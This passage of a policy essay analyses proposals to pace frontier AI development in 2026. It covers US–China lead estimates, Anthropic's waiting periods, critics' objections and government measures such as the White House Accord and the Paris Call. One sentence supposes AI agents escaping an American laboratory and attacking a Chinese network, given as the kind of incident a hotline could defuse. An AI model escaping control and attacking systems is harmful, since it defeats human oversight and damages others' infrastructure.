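Opponents who consider any slowdown reckless see China as the rival in the game. They argue that American inspectors cannot check Chinese laboratories, so the chance of catching a violation is close to zero. If the United States slowed down and China raced, they warn, an authoritarian government would have the most powerful AI. Amodei shares this fear and cites it as a reason to reject a full pause.

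He replies that the United States has time to spare. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would use up between a sixth and a third of such a lead if the race is to automate AI research. If the race is to automate white-collar work, the wait could use up five months, which is most of a six-month lead. The United States could therefore accept the waiting period if it has a one-year lead, but would risk losing a six-month lead.

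China's shortage of chips supports the longer estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently. The gap between these two sites may differ from the gap between the countries, and good research can make up for some missing chips. Still, China's shortage of computing power would make it hard to exploit a brief American delay.

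In the game, a company or country that slows alone gets 0. A lead raises that payoff, because the leader stays ahead for a while after slowing. Once the payoff rises above 1, slowing is the better reply even to a rival that races. Export controls help preserve the lead, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them. But the controls provide no way to verify what China does with the chips it has, and they may make Beijing less willing to admit inspectors. A government that wanted Chinese cooperation could offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections. Amodei would instead keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety, which protects the lead but gives China less reason to agree.

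### Objections to pacing, and the replies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, objects to letting the industry govern itself. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. He thinks readers should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

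The November principles partly answer this objection, since they would let a government block Anthropic's own training. The proposed speed limit would also help a leader less than it may seem to, because only a model with much greater capabilities triggers the wait, and a company that is catching up might not have to wait at all. Testing and auditing could help the leaders more, because a new competitor would find them harder to afford. Karpf's concern remains reasonable while Congress has passed no law and the companies choose their own limits.

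Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, considers central control of AI the greater danger. An agency that could block any training run would decide who gets the most powerful technology, and a bad government could use the agency to favor friends or keep the best models for itself. Supporters of pacing can answer that a handful of companies already hold that power, with less oversight. They can also propose limits on the agency, such as having it enforce published tests that companies can challenge in court. Such limits would reduce the danger Zuckerberg describes, though a government determined to abuse the agency might ignore them. There is disagreement within Meta too, since the chief scientist of its AI division signed the employees' statement.

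Mowshowitz argues that pacing is too weak. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz says Anthropic leads others into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that companies can make the risk acceptable through careful work and moderate caution, and he doubts that they can.

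Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He implies that the offer is grossly inadequate, and wants Anthropic to abandon the project. Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because Lifland's group expects a 14-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by only about two weeks in total.

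Amodei answers such critics that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay it whatever others do. They assume different payoffs. Stopping alone is a sacrifice if a company that races alongside its rivals still gets a payoff of 1. But if the race kills everyone, a company loses nothing by finishing second, and even a few months' delay is worth having. The dispute has grown into a debate over whether companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in favor.

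### What governments did

Governments responded within weeks, mostly with voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China hotline | September | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Inspections or limits |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Legal force or limits on pace |
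| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 9 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, and the US and China |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | November 23 | A request for a global framework within a year | Any commitment by governments |

The White House Accord comes closest to meeting the employees' request. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The administration has told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term in the accord's title therefore means AI in general, and the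 accord does not restrict superintelligence in the usual sense.

Amodei welcomed the accord, saying it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor may visit once a year and read what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator works there continuously. In the game's terms, auditors raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its promises, but the accord sets no penalty for doing so and includes no promise to slow down.

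The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, agents that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese network. Because it relies on each government to report honestly, it is useful for accidents, which both sides want to contain, but not for detecting a secret training run.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but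 if METR's estimate holds, Anthropic would make as much progress in that year as it previously made in two.

### Whether anything has slowed

Anthropic has taken the most visible steps. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. According to Parekh, it has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, and is moving over 100 more. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident prompted the pretraining delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses.

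He called a six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It may be, for a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind or ahead. But Lifland's group expects such a delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The two judgments are compatible, because a delay can cost one company sales while hardly affecting how fast AI improves.

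Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning of the news, to $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the rise alongside growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates. A one-day price change is weak evidence about the cost of waiting, but it is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

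The releases that autumn show no slowdown. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 by the end of September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 by November. OpenAI and Google kept releasing models, and Meta introduced its most capable ones yet. Releases are a poor guide to the pace of research, though, because companies finish much of the work months earlier. Anthropic's halt to releases could mislead the public, since its products would stop improving while its internal models kept improving.

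The better measures also show acceleration, but nearly all the data come from before the November steps. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29, and OpenAI published its loss figures on November 22. The first real test will come in 2027, when Anthropic trains its delayed model and the 14-day wait applies to it. If Anthropic then lets METR back in and both the capability index and the loss curve have flattened, pacing will have had a measurable effect. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has also called for guardrails, but by early December no other frontier company had announced a waiting period.
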